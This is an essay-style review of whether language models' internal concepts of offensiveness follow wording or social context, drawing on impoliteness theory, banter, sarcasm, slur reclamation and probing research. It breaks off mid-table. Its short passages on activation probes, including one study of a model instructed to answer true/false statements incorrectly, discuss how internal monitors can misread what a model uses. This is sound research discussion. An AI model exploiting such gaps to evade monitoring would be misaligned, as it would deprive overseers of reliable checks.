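# Do language models' internal concepts of offensiveness match how offense works in context?

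## The question and the background it needs

Offense is the hurt or affront that a listener or target takes from an utterance in its situation. Suppose a man sees a close friend lock her keys in her car and says, "You idiot." She laughs. The next morning he says the same to a stranger who is holding up the queue at a ticket machine, and the stranger is hurt. The words are identical, but the relationship between speaker and listener is different. A Lancaster University guide to analyzing impoliteness warns against just counting insults, because name-calling can be banter, friendly rudeness that strengthens a bond.

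Polite words can also insult. In 2016 Nikki Haley, then governor of South Carolina, answered an insult from Donald Trump by tweeting "Bless your heart." Language Log's *Bless your heart* quotes a newspaper article that describes the phrase as a subtle Southern way of insulting someone without calling them an idiot to their face. But a linguist named Hazen told MEL Magazine that people also say it out of real concern, so adding the phrase to a list of insults would not be enough to identify when it is one.

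Researchers have found signals inside language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that separate offensive text from harmless text. It is less clear what these signals respond to. One hypothesis is that they respond to lexical cues, which are words and phrases, such as swear words and slurs, that suggest offense whatever the situation. The model's internal concept of offensiveness would then respond equally to "You idiot" at the car and at the ticket machine, and hardly at all to Haley's tweet. The other hypothesis is that the concept depends on offense in context, where context means who speaks to whom, their relationship, what came before, and how the remark is taken. The signal should then be weak at the car, strong at the ticket machine, and fairly strong for the tweet. The two hypotheses predict the same thing for most of what people write, since people who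 shout slurs at strangers usually mean to hurt them.

A mixture is probably more likely than either pure case. A signal might rise at a swear word, then fall partway when the surrounding text describes two friends. It might handle banter but miss condescension. Wording is also decent evidence about the situation. In a study of a large collection of texts, Culpeper and van Dorst found a few set formulas strongly associated with impolite contexts, including insulting forms of address of the "you idiot" type, dismissals and demands for silence. Taboo words did not seem to strengthen the association, although the researchers call their evidence for this weak. A model that relied on wording alone would therefore often be right, and swear words might not be its most useful cues.

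### What a language model computes

A language model is a program that estimates how likely each possible continuation of a text is. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) traces this approach to speech recognition research in the 1970s. Developers train a modern model by running enormous amounts of text through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. A model can learn to separate rude text from polite text without a hand-written rule about insults, because the difference helps it predict what people write next.

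The program first splits the text into tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes pieces of words. It then looks up a list of numbers for each token. At this stage, the list for "idiot" contains no information about the friend, the keys or the ticket machine.

That information can arrive in the layers, the successive stages of computation through which the lists then pass. Nearly all current language models share a design called the transformer, in which each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between tokens, so that the list for "idiot" can take in something from "friend" or "keys" earlier in the text. The second, a small network called a multilayer perceptron, reworks each token's list separately. Neither part overwrites what was there. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in their survey of research on the inner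 workings of models, each part adds its result to a running total:

*list after the layer = list before the layer + output of attention + output of the perceptron*

An activation is the list of numbers a model uses to represent a piece of text at a given layer. Each token has one at every layer, and in a model of ordinary size each list has thousands of entries. To look for a concept "inside" a model, researchers usually examine its activations.

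This design leaves both hypotheses open. Attention lets the model use the situation when it processes the word, but training may not have produced an offensiveness signal that does so. In models that generate text, attention reaches only backward, to earlier tokens. The activation at "idiot" can therefore reflect a friendship that the text has already described, but not the laugh that comes afterward. Any effect of the laugh can appear only in the activations at later tokens, so a researcher who reads the signal only at the insult will miss it.

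### What it means for a model to have a concept

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that someone can identify across different instances or contexts, such as "a dog" or "words of praise". A concept can meet this definition even if a single word isn't enough to recognize it. A reader needs the rest of the sentence to know whether "bank" means a financial institution or the edge of a river, yet the concept of a financial institution stays much the same across sentences. Offense in context would be a concept of this kind. Detecting it takes knowledge of the situation, but the detector finds the same sort of thing at the ticket machine and in Haley's tweet.

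Saying that a model has such a concept can mean two things. The weaker claim is that the model encodes the information, so researchers can read it from the activations, usually by training a simple classifier called a probe. The stronger claim is that the model uses the information, so changing it changes the model's output. A successful probe supports only the weaker claim. As Barez and colleagues point out, an activation can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and a probe can also succeed by detecting something that often accompanies the property, as swear words often accompany offense.

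A model's internal states can contain information that its output does not reflect. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that when a model had chosen the wrong answer from roughly fifty candidates, a probe on its final layer recovered the right answer 73.9 percent of the time, about 37 times the rate of guessing.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, went further and intervened on the activations. They studied a probe for truth in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model was told to judge factual statements "True" or "False" and to answer incorrectly. They decomposed the activations into sparse features (learned components, only a few of which are active at once). They then ranked the features by how closely each lined up with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to each one. Only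 twelve features were in the top hundred of both rankings.

When Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 features that ranked high on both lists, the model's answer flipped on 13 percent of statements. Removing larger shared sets raised the figure to 27 percent. Removing 16 features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent, compared with 1 percent for features chosen at random. Yet removing these probe-only features shifted the probe's reading almost five times as much as removing the shared ones did.

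This result comes from one probe in one model, and the gap was smaller on statements not used in the ranking (about 12 percent against 8.5). Choosing features by both their activity and their alignment with the probe also found more of the ones that drove the answers. So the probe captured some of what the model used, along with a good deal that it did not use.

If a researcher removes a piece of information from a model and the output stays the same, the model may still have used that information, because it can be stored in several places at once. Similarly, Barez and colleagues note that although researchers have found a direction in the activations that controls refusal, a chatbot's tendency to decline requests, that direction is not necessarily the model's only representation of refusal. The phrase "the model's concept of offensiveness" needs the same caution, since a model may have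 several such concepts, and one may follow words more closely than another.

A language model very plausibly encodes the relationship between two speakers, because friendship helps to predict what people say next. A study of offense also needs to answer the harder questions of whether the model's signal for offensiveness changes with that information and whether that signal affects what the model writes.

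### Toxicity and offense

Most engineering work in this area measures toxicity, which is narrower than offense and easier to measure. The most influential definition comes from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, whose *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* describes a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. In practice, toxicity is a label that raters, or software trained on their ratings, attach to text.

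Offense happens between people, and someone can take offense without leaving a discussion or leave without taking offense. The friend at the car hears a rude remark and stays. Someone whom a remark has really hurt may also stay, to argue. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) collects evidence that the link between toxicity and leaving is unreliable in general. In one experiment, removing toxic content from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there. Another study found that toxic conversations on Twitter tended to grow larger trees of replies. Neither result is decisive, since time on a platform is not the same as staying in one discussion, and the Twitter finding is only a correlation. Even so, the paper seems right to conclude that the definition treats something that depends on the reader as a property of the text.

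*ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) defines the term more broadly, as any language that conveys hateful, derogatory or offensive ideas. It separates explicit toxicity, which in its plainest form uses words that are almost always toxic, from implicit toxicity. The implicit kind includes harmful claims in clean language and remarks that state one thing while implying another, such as a barbed "Bless your heart". Annotators judged Reddit comments inside the threads where people had posted them, whereas many existing datasets present each post alone. An annotator who sees only "You idiot" cannot tell the car example from the ticket machine example, and neither can a classifier that learns from the annotator's label.

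### Perspective API

Much of the research on toxicity in language models relies on one classifier, Perspective API, a free online service that Jigsaw launched in 2017. Other programs send it a piece of text and receive a score between 0 and 1. According to Google's *When computers learn to swear*, the post that announced the service, the score reflects how similar a comment is to comments that people had called toxic or likely to make someone leave a conversation. The score therefore measures resemblance to other comments, not how badly anyone was hurt. The service also gives separate scores for attributes such as insult, profanity, threat and identity attack.

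Publishers including the New York Times built Perspective into their comment systems, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it. Of these, 61 use it to evaluate language models and 29 use it to filter their training text. The filtering matters here because Perspective's scores may have helped determine what some models learned from, before anyone looked inside those models for a concept of offensiveness.

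Perspective receives no information about the speaker, the target or their relationship, so "You idiot" on its own gets the same score whether the listener is a friend or a stranger. Even if a model's internal signal closely matched Perspective's scores, the match could not distinguish between the two hypotheses. The scores also have other flaws as labels, including bias against some dialects.

Jigsaw will close the service after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It attributes the closure to lower demand for a standalone tool and will not directly help users move to a replacement. After that date, nobody will be able to rescore a text to check a published figure. Hartmann and colleagues have released stored scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets, which should let researchers check some older results. Anyone who later writes new test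 sentences, such as matched pairs of friendly and hostile insults, will need a different measure.

### Why the answer matters for safety

Weidinger and colleagues listed toxic language among the risks of language models because it can incite hatred or violence or cause offense. Several methods for reducing such risks now depend on the model's internal concept of harm. Some monitor the model's activations for warning signs, some alter those activations to change its behavior, and some train the model on its own judgments instead of human labels. If the concept follows lexical cues, these methods will tend to flag banter between friends and miss polite contempt. Training could then make the error worse, because no human would correct the model's labels.

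## How rude words can be friendly and polite words can insult

Most explanations of why a remark hurts start with face, the public self-image that a person wants others to respect. The sociologist Erving Goffman made the word a technical term. In *Interaction Ritual*, Goffman (1982) wrote that people claim a certain standing in each social encounter, which the others can honor or deny. He described his subject as "moments and their men," putting the situation before the person, and offense also depends on the situation. The same person can have a lot of face to lose in front of strangers at a ticket machine and almost none with an old friend beside a locked car.

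The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson split face in two. Positive face is the wish for others to like and approve of you. Negative face is the wish to act without interference. An insult threatens the first and an order threatens the second, and Brown and Levinson called any such move a face-threatening act. In their theory, best known in its 1987 version, the weight of the act is a sum:

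*W = D + P + R*

D is the social distance between speaker and listener, P is the listener's power over the speaker, and R is how serious an imposition their culture considers the act. Suppose each runs from 1 to 5, and the act is telling someone they have made a stupid mistake, with R at 3. For the friend at the car, distance and power are both 1, so W = 1 + 1 + 3 = 5. For the stranger at the ticket machine, distance rises to 5, so W = 5 + 1 + 3 = 9. For a boss the man knows slightly, W might be 3 + 5 + 3 = 11. The numbers are only illustrative, but the ranking seems right.

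Speakers choose their wording after judging the weight, so wording is not one of the variables. When the weight is low, they can speak bluntly. As it rises, they add apologies and hedges, then only hint, and finally say nothing. "You idiot" is about as blunt as wording gets, so it suits a weight of 5 but is far too blunt for a weight of 11. Much everyday offense plausibly comes from this kind of mismatch. Wording does affect R indirectly, because it helps determine which act the speaker performs. But a speaker can tell someone about a stupid mistake in many ways without changing any of the three numbers.

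People's judgments of commands support the power term. In a study that the linguist Jonathan Culpeper describes in Lancaster University's *Contexts*, people did not find an ordinary command at all impolite when a powerful speaker gave it to someone with less power. They judged a command from an employee to a boss, or from a recruit to a sergeant, strongly impolite simply because it was a command.

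The formula works less well for condescension. When Culpeper asked people about remarks that had offended them, they most often labelled the remarks "patronising." A patronizing speaker is often talking to someone who has no power over them, so P is low and the weight should be small. The remark hurts because the speaker assumes a superiority that the listener does not accept. A measure of power therefore needs to cover legitimacy as well as rank. Other scholars have questioned whether the theory holds in every culture, as Brown and Levinson intended it to.

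### Rudeness on purpose

Brown and Levinson mainly studied how speakers try to protect each other's face. In 1996 Culpeper inverted their theory and listed the ways people attack it. Lancaster University's *Strategies* lists the bald attack first, which is direct and unambiguous. Attacks on positive face include snubbing someone, shutting them out of an activity, swearing and name-calling. Attacks on negative face include frightening people, ridiculing them, standing too close and interrupting. A speaker can also leave the listener to infer the insult, or withhold politeness where the listener expects it, for example by not thanking them for a present. The last entry is sarcasm or mock politeness, in which the speaker uses polite forms but is obviously insincere.

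Only a few of these strategies need particular words, and one, failing to say thank you, needs none. Another is addressing someone close by title and surname, which insults them with a respectful form of address. A search for swear words and insulting names would cover two of the listed strategies. Culpeper found that the detailed strategies matched the advice in a North American manual on rudeness well. The broad headings have held up less well, because real examples often fall under more than one.

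In joint work from 2003, Culpeper defined impoliteness as communication designed to attack face. The later definition, in Lancaster University's *Definitions of Impoliteness*, is "a negative attitude towards specific behaviours occurring in specific contexts." People take this attitude when behavior conflicts with how they expect it to be, want it to be or think it ought to be. The behavior must also have emotional consequences for someone, or be presumed to. Intention is no longer central to the definition because nobody can directly observe another person's intentions, but people still take more offense at a remark they believe was deliberate.

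On this definition a sentence cannot be impolite by itself, because expectations change with the setting. Shouting and strong language might seem extremely rude to an older resident of a quiet cul-de-sac and pass without comment in a football crowd. Expectations also differ somewhat between countries. Culpeper and colleagues collected 500 reports of offensive remarks for Lancaster University's *Cultures*, 100 each from students in England, China, Finland, Germany and Turkey. Students everywhere took offense at broadly similar things, but the English reports more often involved damage to an individual's face, and the Chinese ones a breach of social norms or rights. An unusual number of the English students took offense purely at the lexical cue, the taboo language itself, so the two hypotheses about a model's internal concept can both be partly true of people.

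Whether a remark offends also depends on the listener's history. Someone who has recently faced unfair criticism of their appearance is much more likely to hear the next comment on it as an attack. Culpeper also suggests that people can lose more face when the subject is more sensitive for them and when they feel more exposed. A colleague's work is usually a more sensitive subject than their shoes, unless they care a great deal about fashion.

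### Friendly insults

Culpeper once arrived at a party at seven in the evening, but it had begun at 17:00 and was almost over. When he explained his mistake, the host, a friend, said, "You silly bugger." Culpeper took no offense. In the Lancaster University guide, he explains that mock impoliteness, or rude words that the people involved understand as friendly, relies on a mismatch between the words and the relationship. Signals such as a laugh or a smile usually help.

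In 1983 the linguist Geoffrey Leech described how a listener might recognise a rude remark as friendly. Under Leech's Banter Principle, a speaker shows solidarity by saying something obviously impolite and obviously untrue. The listener sees that the remark cannot be sincere and concludes that the speaker means something friendly. Culpeper, van Dorst and Gillings (2025), in *A corpus-based exploration of British English impoliteness formulae*, broadly adopt this description and cite supporting results from Vergis (2017). Vergis found that people took rude remarks as more teasing and friendly when they judged the speaker to be less sincere, and that harsh remarks between people who were close did not come across as hostile.

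Banter can go wrong when the listener is less sure than the speaker that the insult is untrue. If the woman at the car has been worrying about her memory, she may take "You idiot" as a serious comment on it, even though her friend means it as an exaggeration and they are as close as ever.

Leech's account also leaves out some banter. Friends often say rude things just to be funny, without implying a compliment. And among young Greek men who are close, *malaka*, a conventional term of abuse, has become a routine way to show solidarity, so it makes no false claim for the listener to detect. Reclaimed slurs may work in a similar way.

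In work published in 1972, William Labov described a competitive game in which insults also had to be untrue, and everyone present had to know it. Black teenagers in Harlem traded elaborate insults, often about one another's mothers, while their friends judged the insults. A player answered a ritual insult with another, preferably a better one. If an insult came too close to the truth, the target denied it or made excuses, and the exchange was no longer a game. The reply therefore showed whether the insult was part of the game. Van Olmen, Andersson and Culpeper note in *Inherent linguistic impoliteness* that inventive insults have long been associated with friendly exchanges. But people also invent insults to make them hurt more, so inventiveness is only a hint that an insult is friendly.

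In 1940, the anthropologist A. R. Radcliffe-Brown described joking relationships, in which custom permits, and sometimes requires, one person to tease another, often a relative by marriage, who must take no offense. Because both people know how they are related, they don't have to infer friendliness from the remark itself. Custom does not permit the same teasing outside that relationship. Army recruits are in a loosely similar position because they probably know that verbal abuse is part of the training, although no one would call the arrangement friendly.

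Most friends have no such rule and have to establish the joke as they go. Michael Haugh and Derek Bousfield (2012) studied how groups of men in Australia and northwest Britain do this. They distinguished jocular mockery, where a speaker playfully belittles something that matters to the target, from jocular abuse, where the speaker playfully applies a conventionally offensive label. The men very often treated both as harmless, even though they were potentially impolite. The speaker signals play, perhaps by exaggerating or laughing, but the target still has to accept it. In *Jocular mockery, (dis)affiliation and face* (2010), Haugh examined how targets go along with mockery or resist it. He later described jocular mockery as a recognizable, recurrent practice in everyday talk among Anglo-Australians. Teasing can go wrong even where it is routine. On the 2012 Australian and British series of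 *Big Brother*, people often judged a tease negatively when the teaser wanted to amuse others at the target's expense or delivered it without affection.

Culpeper thinks context removes the offense from rude words less easily than these examples suggest. Drawing on research in social cognition, he argues in the Lancaster University guide that rude language is salient, and that many people react to it with little thought instead of looking carefully for reasons not to take offense. This seems to conflict with Vergis's finding that closeness removed the hostility from harsh remarks. Both could be right if people register closeness without effort but need more thought to take account of a reason such as "this is part of the training."

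How rude a remark seems also depends on how rude the exchange already is. Culpeper found three lines of graffiti on a library desk at Lancaster, apparently by three different writers. The first wished students luck with their exams. The second answered with obscene questions about the first writer's sexuality and mother. The third called the second "very harsh" and added a vulgar insult. The third line seemed much less impolite to Culpeper than the second, partly because the insults differed and partly because the second writer had already lowered the standard of politeness. People tend to treat others as they have just been treated, so a rude reply to a rude remark seems more like a fair exchange. This is one linguist's interpretation of a single example, but most people who have watched an argument develop will recognize the effect.

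### Polite insults

Mock politeness is the reverse of banter, because the speaker uses polite words to insult. Leech explained it with a second principle, the irony principle, under which a speaker who has to offend stays polite on the surface and lets the listener infer the offensive point.

*Beyond mock politeness* (Levant, Kuzai and Morin, 2026) starts from a more detailed account by the philosopher Elisabeth Camp. For example, someone might say "Thanks for holding the door" to a person who has let it swing shut. The thanks would suit a person who had held the door, which ranks high on a scale of considerate behavior, so the speaker is pretending to place the listener high on that scale. The listener knows what happened to the door, and so sees how low the speaker really places them. Anyone else would also need to know about the door to recognize the insult, because the sentence alone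 expresses only gratitude.

A sarcastic thank-you fails as an insult if the listener thinks it is sincere. The speaker can also deny that it was sarcastic, and Camp regards this deniability as part of sarcasm's usefulness.

Evidence is mixed on whether polite wording softens an insult. Lancaster University reports that one study found that relatively direct and relatively indirect impoliteness both tended to produce more offense. Another study's results were similarly uneven and differed between close and distant relationships. These studies aren't conclusive, but they don't support the idea that offense simply increases with bluntness.

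Culpeper's 1996 list treated sarcasm and mock politeness as one thing. Taylor (2015), in *Mock Politeness in English and Italian*, separated them by looking at what people complain about. Taylor gathered about 96 million words from two online forums, the British Mumsnet and the Italian alfemminile, and studied the labels users applied to such behavior, including "sarcastic" and "patronising." Taylor found that mock politeness was not the same as sarcasm and took more varied forms than existing theory had suggested. The label people chose depended partly on their own role in the exchange and on the gender of the person they were describing. The method usefully starts from people's own complaints instead of a researcher's guess about which sentences are rude, but it will tend to miss polite insults that nobody remarks on.

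Some polite phrases are becoming cues for insult. Among British forum users, "HTH," short for "hope that helps," is now also used as a put-down at the end of an unwelcome correction. The sincere use is still more common, but users already recognize the insulting one. "Bless your heart" is probably further along in the same change. A model could learn such a cue from enough text without understanding what makes a particular use insulting, just as it could learn that "idiot" is usually hostile.

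Sarcasm does not always need a polite surface. Levant and colleagues studied sarcastic questions in three collections of American English. One example from an online debate is "Are you ignorant, or are you lying?" It has the form of an honest question with two possible answers, but either answer insults the person who gives it. Levant and colleagues argue that such questions work more like open insults than like mock politeness. A model that followed lexical cues would have a fair chance of detecting this insult, since "ignorant" and "lying" are plain accusations. It would have far fewer cues in another of their examples, "Is this ancient Greece or something?", which mocks someone's view as hopelessly outdated.

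People used sarcastic questions to attack face more often in online political debate than in spoken conversation or unscripted television. Levant and colleagues attribute this to greater social distance, anonymity, and a lower chance that the parties are building the joke together. All three explanations are plausible, and the first fits Brown and Levinson's formula. But debate forums also differ from spoken conversation in subject matter and in who takes part, so the comparison cannot show how much each factor contributes.

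### Whether words can be rude in themselves

Cases like these have persuaded many linguists that no expression is polite or impolite in itself. Fraser and Nolen said so in 1981, and the view is now close to orthodoxy. Miriam Locher defends a version in which people judge a remark against norms they learned in earlier encounters. On this view, a researcher who labels a sentence as rude without knowing who heard it has left out the hearer's judgment, which determines whether it was rude.

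Culpeper (2010) argued in *Conventionalized impoliteness formulae* that expressions can still be impolite in some sense. Van Olmen and colleagues support this by noting that people can rank phrases by rudeness without any context, which would be puzzling if the phrases contributed nothing. They add that listeners could not keep up with a conversation if they had to work out the politeness of every expression from scratch. They favor Marina Terkourafi's account, in which people who repeatedly meet an expression in the same sort of situation store the two together, giving the expression a default reading. Listeners assume that reading unless something in the situation cancels it.

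Terkourafi developed this account for polite phrases, which people use constantly. Most people are insulted far less often, so direct experience may not explain how rude phrases get their defaults. Culpeper's answer is that people can learn them from talk about rudeness, which is common. In the British conversations that Culpeper and colleagues examined, 27 percent of the rude formulas were marked by at least one of three raters as reports or discussions of rudeness, such as retelling an argument.

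Culpeper accepts that context can overrule any formula, and most of his opponents accept that people bring stored knowledge about expressions to a new situation. The strength of a phrase's default reading therefore matters more than whether it has one. Culpeper and colleagues checked 33 instances of each of seven formulas and judged whether each occurred in an impolite context.

| Formula | Share in impolite contexts |
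|---|---|
| "shut up" | 90.9% |
| "fuck off," "piss off" | 87.9% |
| "go away" | 72.7% |
| "you" plus an insult, as in "you moron" | 63.6% |
| "fuck you," "damn you" | 45.5% |
| "get lost," "get out" | 42.4% |
| "you are" plus a criticism, as in "you are so stupid" | 39.4% |

"Go away" was a better sign of impoliteness than "fuck you." Overall, 63.2 percent of uses were counted as impolite, but this overstates how often anyone present took offense, because the researchers included banter and reported rudeness. They included banter because it works only if everyone agrees that the words are rude to begin with. The samples are also small, and one rater judged every "shut up" impolite while another judged only 73 percent impolite.

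The three raters first worked from a spreadsheet that had lost the speaker labels, and all of them had trouble interpreting some lines. They went back to the full transcripts to see who was speaking to whom and how people replied. Their agreement was then substantial on impoliteness but much weaker on banter. At least one rater saw banter in 38 of the 231 instances, but all three saw it in only six. The transcripts lacked tone of voice, gestures and most of the history between the speakers. A language model that reads only a transcript also lacks this information, so some of its errors about banter would come from that gap instead of a poor concept of offense.

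Van Olmen and colleagues ran a similar check on web text, using 200 English examples of "you" followed by a noun, sometimes with an adjective in between. They judged 75 percent impolite. Another 12 percent contained an apparent insult that offended nobody, half in sexual exchanges and half in playful ones between people who were close ("you magnificent bastard"). The rest included sympathy, compliments and plain forms of address. All 16 uses of "idiot" were impolite, compared with eight of the 11 uses of "bastard." In Dutch, 68.5 percent of cases were impolite, and in Polish, 92 percent were, so the construction is a stronger cue of impoliteness in some languages than in others.

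The construction can even turn a harmless noun into an insult. In one example, a laughing character throws snowballs at another man, missing every time, and shouts "you theoretician." A list of bad words would miss this, but a model that had learned the pattern might not. So lexical cues can include grammatical patterns, and a model that tracked them well could look sophisticated while ignoring the situation.

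Wording is therefore fair evidence of offense, though context can override it, and the errors from relying on it would be concentrated in certain settings. A reader who treated every "you idiot" as hostile would do well on web text in general, where strangers argue, but badly on messages between close friends, where the exceptions are concentrated. That reader could score well on a mixed collection of comments and still misjudge almost every conversation of one kind.

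A concept of offense that follows the situation should respond to at least the following, even when the words stay the same:

- how close the speaker and listener are, since friends usually tolerate more bluntness than strangers
- how much power each has over the other, and whether the listener accepts the speaker's claim to it
- how sensitive the subject is for this listener, and who else hears the remark
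- what has just happened, which can make an insult obviously untrue or thanks obviously undeserved
- what people expect in that setting and group
- how rude the conversation has already been
- signs of the speaker's intention, such as tone or laughter, and the way the listener responds

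## Reclaimed slurs and disagreement about what offends

A slur is a term that denigrates people for belonging to a group, such as a race, a religion or a sexual orientation. A reclaimed slur is one that members of the targeted group use among themselves without contempt. Friendship alone does not make this use acceptable, although it resembles banter. The man at the car can call his friend an idiot because they are close. But if he is straight and she is a lesbian, their closeness may not entitle him to use a slur that her lesbian friends use with her every day.

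The speaker's group membership therefore affects whether a slur offends. Slurs are the hardest case for a model's concept of offense because a written post often doesn't reveal that membership.

### Why slurs offend

*The Pragmatics of Slurs* (Bolinger, 2015) explains the offense of slurs in much the same way as ordinary impoliteness. A slur usually has a neutral counterpart, so a speaker who chooses the slur signals that they endorse the slur and its associations. Other philosophers think the contempt is part of the word's meaning, and *Slurs, Inflammatory Language, and the Specificity Problem* (Jeshion, 2025) defends a theory of this kind. On this theory, a slur used as a weapon picks out the same people as the neutral word, but it also expresses contempt for them as members of the group and presents membership as what they fundamentally are. For example, "mudblood" is the slur in the Harry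 Potter novels for a wizard whose parents have no magic. "Hermione is a mudblood" is true, on Jeshion's view, whenever "Hermione is a muggle-born wizard" is true, but only the first expresses contempt.

Jeshion also separates derogation, which a speaker does, from offense, which is a response. Suppose a homophobic man, with only a like-minded friend listening, directs a slur at a gay man who barely understands English and will never learn what the word means. Nobody takes offense, yet the speaker has derogated the gay man. A model could have learned a concept of either derogation or offense, and only the concept of derogation would apply in this case.

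The main objection to building contempt into a slur's meaning is that speakers can disown the contempt without contradicting themselves. Lepore (2024), in *Inflammatory Language*, points out that someone can call Hermione a mudblood and add that they have nothing but respect for muggle-borns. The remark is still offensive, but it makes sense, whereas it sounds wrong to complain about "that goddamned dog" and then cheerfully add that you are pleased with it. Jeshion replies to one version of the objection that people can feel contempt for a group without believing that the group is despicable. This reply works better for a speaker who denies the belief than for one who professes respect, though a bigot who professes respect may be wrong about their own feelings.

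In 2013 Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore proposed that slurs offend because they are taboo, whatever they mean. This explains why a slur can offend even inside quotation marks, where its meaning should have no effect. For example, when the *New York Times* published an essay that spelled out the n-word in discussing it, the editors added a warning. On this view, in-group use could be exempt from the ban. But Lepore has since rejected the theory, partly because people seem to ban slurs because they offend, rather than the reverse. Many taboo words also aren't slurs, such as the devil's name, which people once avoided for fear of summoning him.

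Lepore and Una Stojnić now argue that a slur offends because its standard sound or spelling triggers bad associations, even when nobody has used the slur. In 2020 a professor at the University of Southern California pronounced a common Mandarin filler word that sounds like the n-word, and some students said it had caused them pain. In writing, the Chinese name Yáo offends when its character contains the sign for a beast but not when it contains the sign for a person, although the two characters sound identical.

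Of these theories, this one is closest to the hypothesis that a model follows lexical cues. If this theory is right, some human offense also follows the form of the word. However, it has trouble explaining reclamation, because a word can sound the same whether or not it offends. In *A Defense of Lexical Accounts of Slurs*, Antony (2025) argues that the sound offends because people recognize a particular word in it, and that this better explains why reclaimed words still offend when someone uses them as slurs.

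Jeshion thinks several mechanisms operate at once. A slur can express contempt, bring a stereotype to mind, add to a history of oppression and break a taboo. This view seems the most plausible, and it means that a model isn't necessarily making a mistake if its signal rises somewhat at a slur in any setting.

### How in-group use escapes the offense

The philosopher Claudia Bianchi argued in 2014 that reclaimed slurs are usually a form of irony. *Slur Reclamation* (Jusińska, 2021) describes her example of a gay man who tells a gay friend that a new colleague is surely gay, but uses the f-word. He means the claim about the colleague, but he echoes the word's usual contempt in order to mock it. This works only if the listener can tell that the speaker rejects the contempt, and belonging to the group is strong evidence of that. A straight friend might reject it just as firmly, but someone who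 overheard them could not be sure.

Jeshion objects that irony leaves the hostile meaning intact, so it cannot explain how "queer" became an ordinary label that people use without irony. Bianchi accepts that words such as "gay" and "queer" no longer work by echo, but does not explain how this change happened.

In Jeshion's own account, a reclaimed slur acquires a second meaning. Some speakers break the old convention and others imitate them, until a new convention joins or replaces the old one. This commonly happens through pride reclamation or insular reclamation. In pride reclamation, members use the word with open pride and present it as a fitting name for the group. Outsiders may then adopt it, as happened with "queer." In insular reclamation, members use the word among themselves to express camaraderie in the face of oppression and do not offer it to outsiders, with the n-word as the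 standard example.

Jusińska replies that this leaves out how the new meaning was first established. The activists who handed out "Queers Read This" flyers at New York's 1990 Pride parade were angry and confrontational, and they needed readers to hear the insult in the word even as they reclaimed it. Jusińska therefore combines the two accounts, arguing that group members first echo the slur, then identify with the echo, and that a new meaning spreads from there. As outsiders adopted "queer," the word lost much of its defiance.

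The two accounts imply different tasks for a model. If a reclaimed slur has a second meaning, a model might identify it from nearby words, as it does with the two senses of "bank." If the use is an echo, the model has to infer the speaker's attitude. Spelling sometimes helps, since the friendly form of the n-word typically ends in "-a" instead of "-er." A model could learn to treat that ending as a sign that the word is harmless, although outsiders can type it too.

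### Offense as a relation between people

Some researchers have tried to build the speaker's position into the definition of offensive speech. *Accounting for Offensive Speech as a Practice of Resistance* (Díaz, Amironesei and colleagues, 2022) starts from drag queens whose playful insults to one another on Twitter had received mistakenly high toxicity scores from Perspective. Trading slurs among friends can strengthen bonds and help people withstand the same words from hostile strangers. Whether such a post offends depends on the relationships among the writer, the person addressed, any group it names and everyone else who sees it. A follow-up, *Relationality and Offensive Speech* (Amironesei and Díaz, 2023), defines offensiveness as a property of social relations instead of specific terms.

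Shared membership does not settle every case. A newcomer to drag may mistake the insults for malice, so Díaz and colleagues look for consent as well as recognition of the practice. Consent and recognition together are still not enough, since two homophobes can agree to trade slurs about gay people. Díaz and colleagues say that a verifiable absence of harm would be enough. This standard is hard to meet because nobody can verify from a post alone that it harmed no one, so the relational account is more useful for identifying the information a text classifier lacks than for providing it.

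Amironesei and Díaz suggest that writing style could supply some of this context, because shared slang or dialect often indicates a shared community. They cite a 2019 experiment in which raters saw an estimate of how likely a tweet was to be in African American English and were asked to think about the author's likely race. The raters then showed less bias when rating the toxicity of tweets in that dialect. It is unclear whether they understood the tweets better or were afraid of looking racist.

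### Disagreement within the targeted groups

Philosophers often write as if each group had a settled understanding of its own slurs. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) tested this with 300 posts, 100 each for the f-word, the b-word and the n-word. They drew the posts from about 12,000 on Twitter and from existing hate speech datasets, selecting posts that an automated classifier had rated either highly toxic or not toxic. All 21 annotators came from the communities concerned. Six LGBTQIA+ people judged the f-word posts, nine women judged the b-word posts and six Black people judged the n-word posts.

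Each annotator answered up to seven questions about a post. They said whether the slur was reclaimed, in Jeshion's pride or insular sense, whether it was derogatory, whom it was aimed at, and in what context it appeared, and they could add a second context. They also said whether they would want a moderation system to report the post as hate speech if its author belonged to the group, and whether they would want this if the author did not.

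Chance and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how often annotators disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

*alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)*

If pairs of annotators disagree 40 percent of the time, and chance would produce disagreement 50 percent of the time, alpha is 1 − 0.4/0.5 = 0.2. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at the level of chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would produce. Researchers usually regard 0.80 as high.

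Alpha averaged 0.15 for the f-word, 0.06 for the n-word and 0.21 for the b-word across the seven questions. Leaving out the optional question raises these averages only to about 0.17, 0.09 and 0.24. Annotators agreed most about whether a use was derogatory, but even on that question alpha never exceeded 0.33. They agreed much less about the type of reclamation, and the annotators of a post never unanimously chose "pride" or "insular." This low agreement is evidence against using Jeshion's categories to label single posts, but weaker evidence against the theory, which describes how a word changes over years.

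Some of the disagreement had mundane causes. One post called women the b-word and said they wanted "a lemonade moment," which one annotator read as a reference to Beyoncé and another as nonsense. A few posts used the f-slur for cigarettes or the b-word for a dog.

Changing only the supposed author had a large effect on whether annotators wanted a post reported:

| Slur | Reported if the author is in the group | Reported if the author is outside it |
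|---|---|---|
| f-word | 28.8% | 56.5% |
| b-word | 40.7% | 56.3% |
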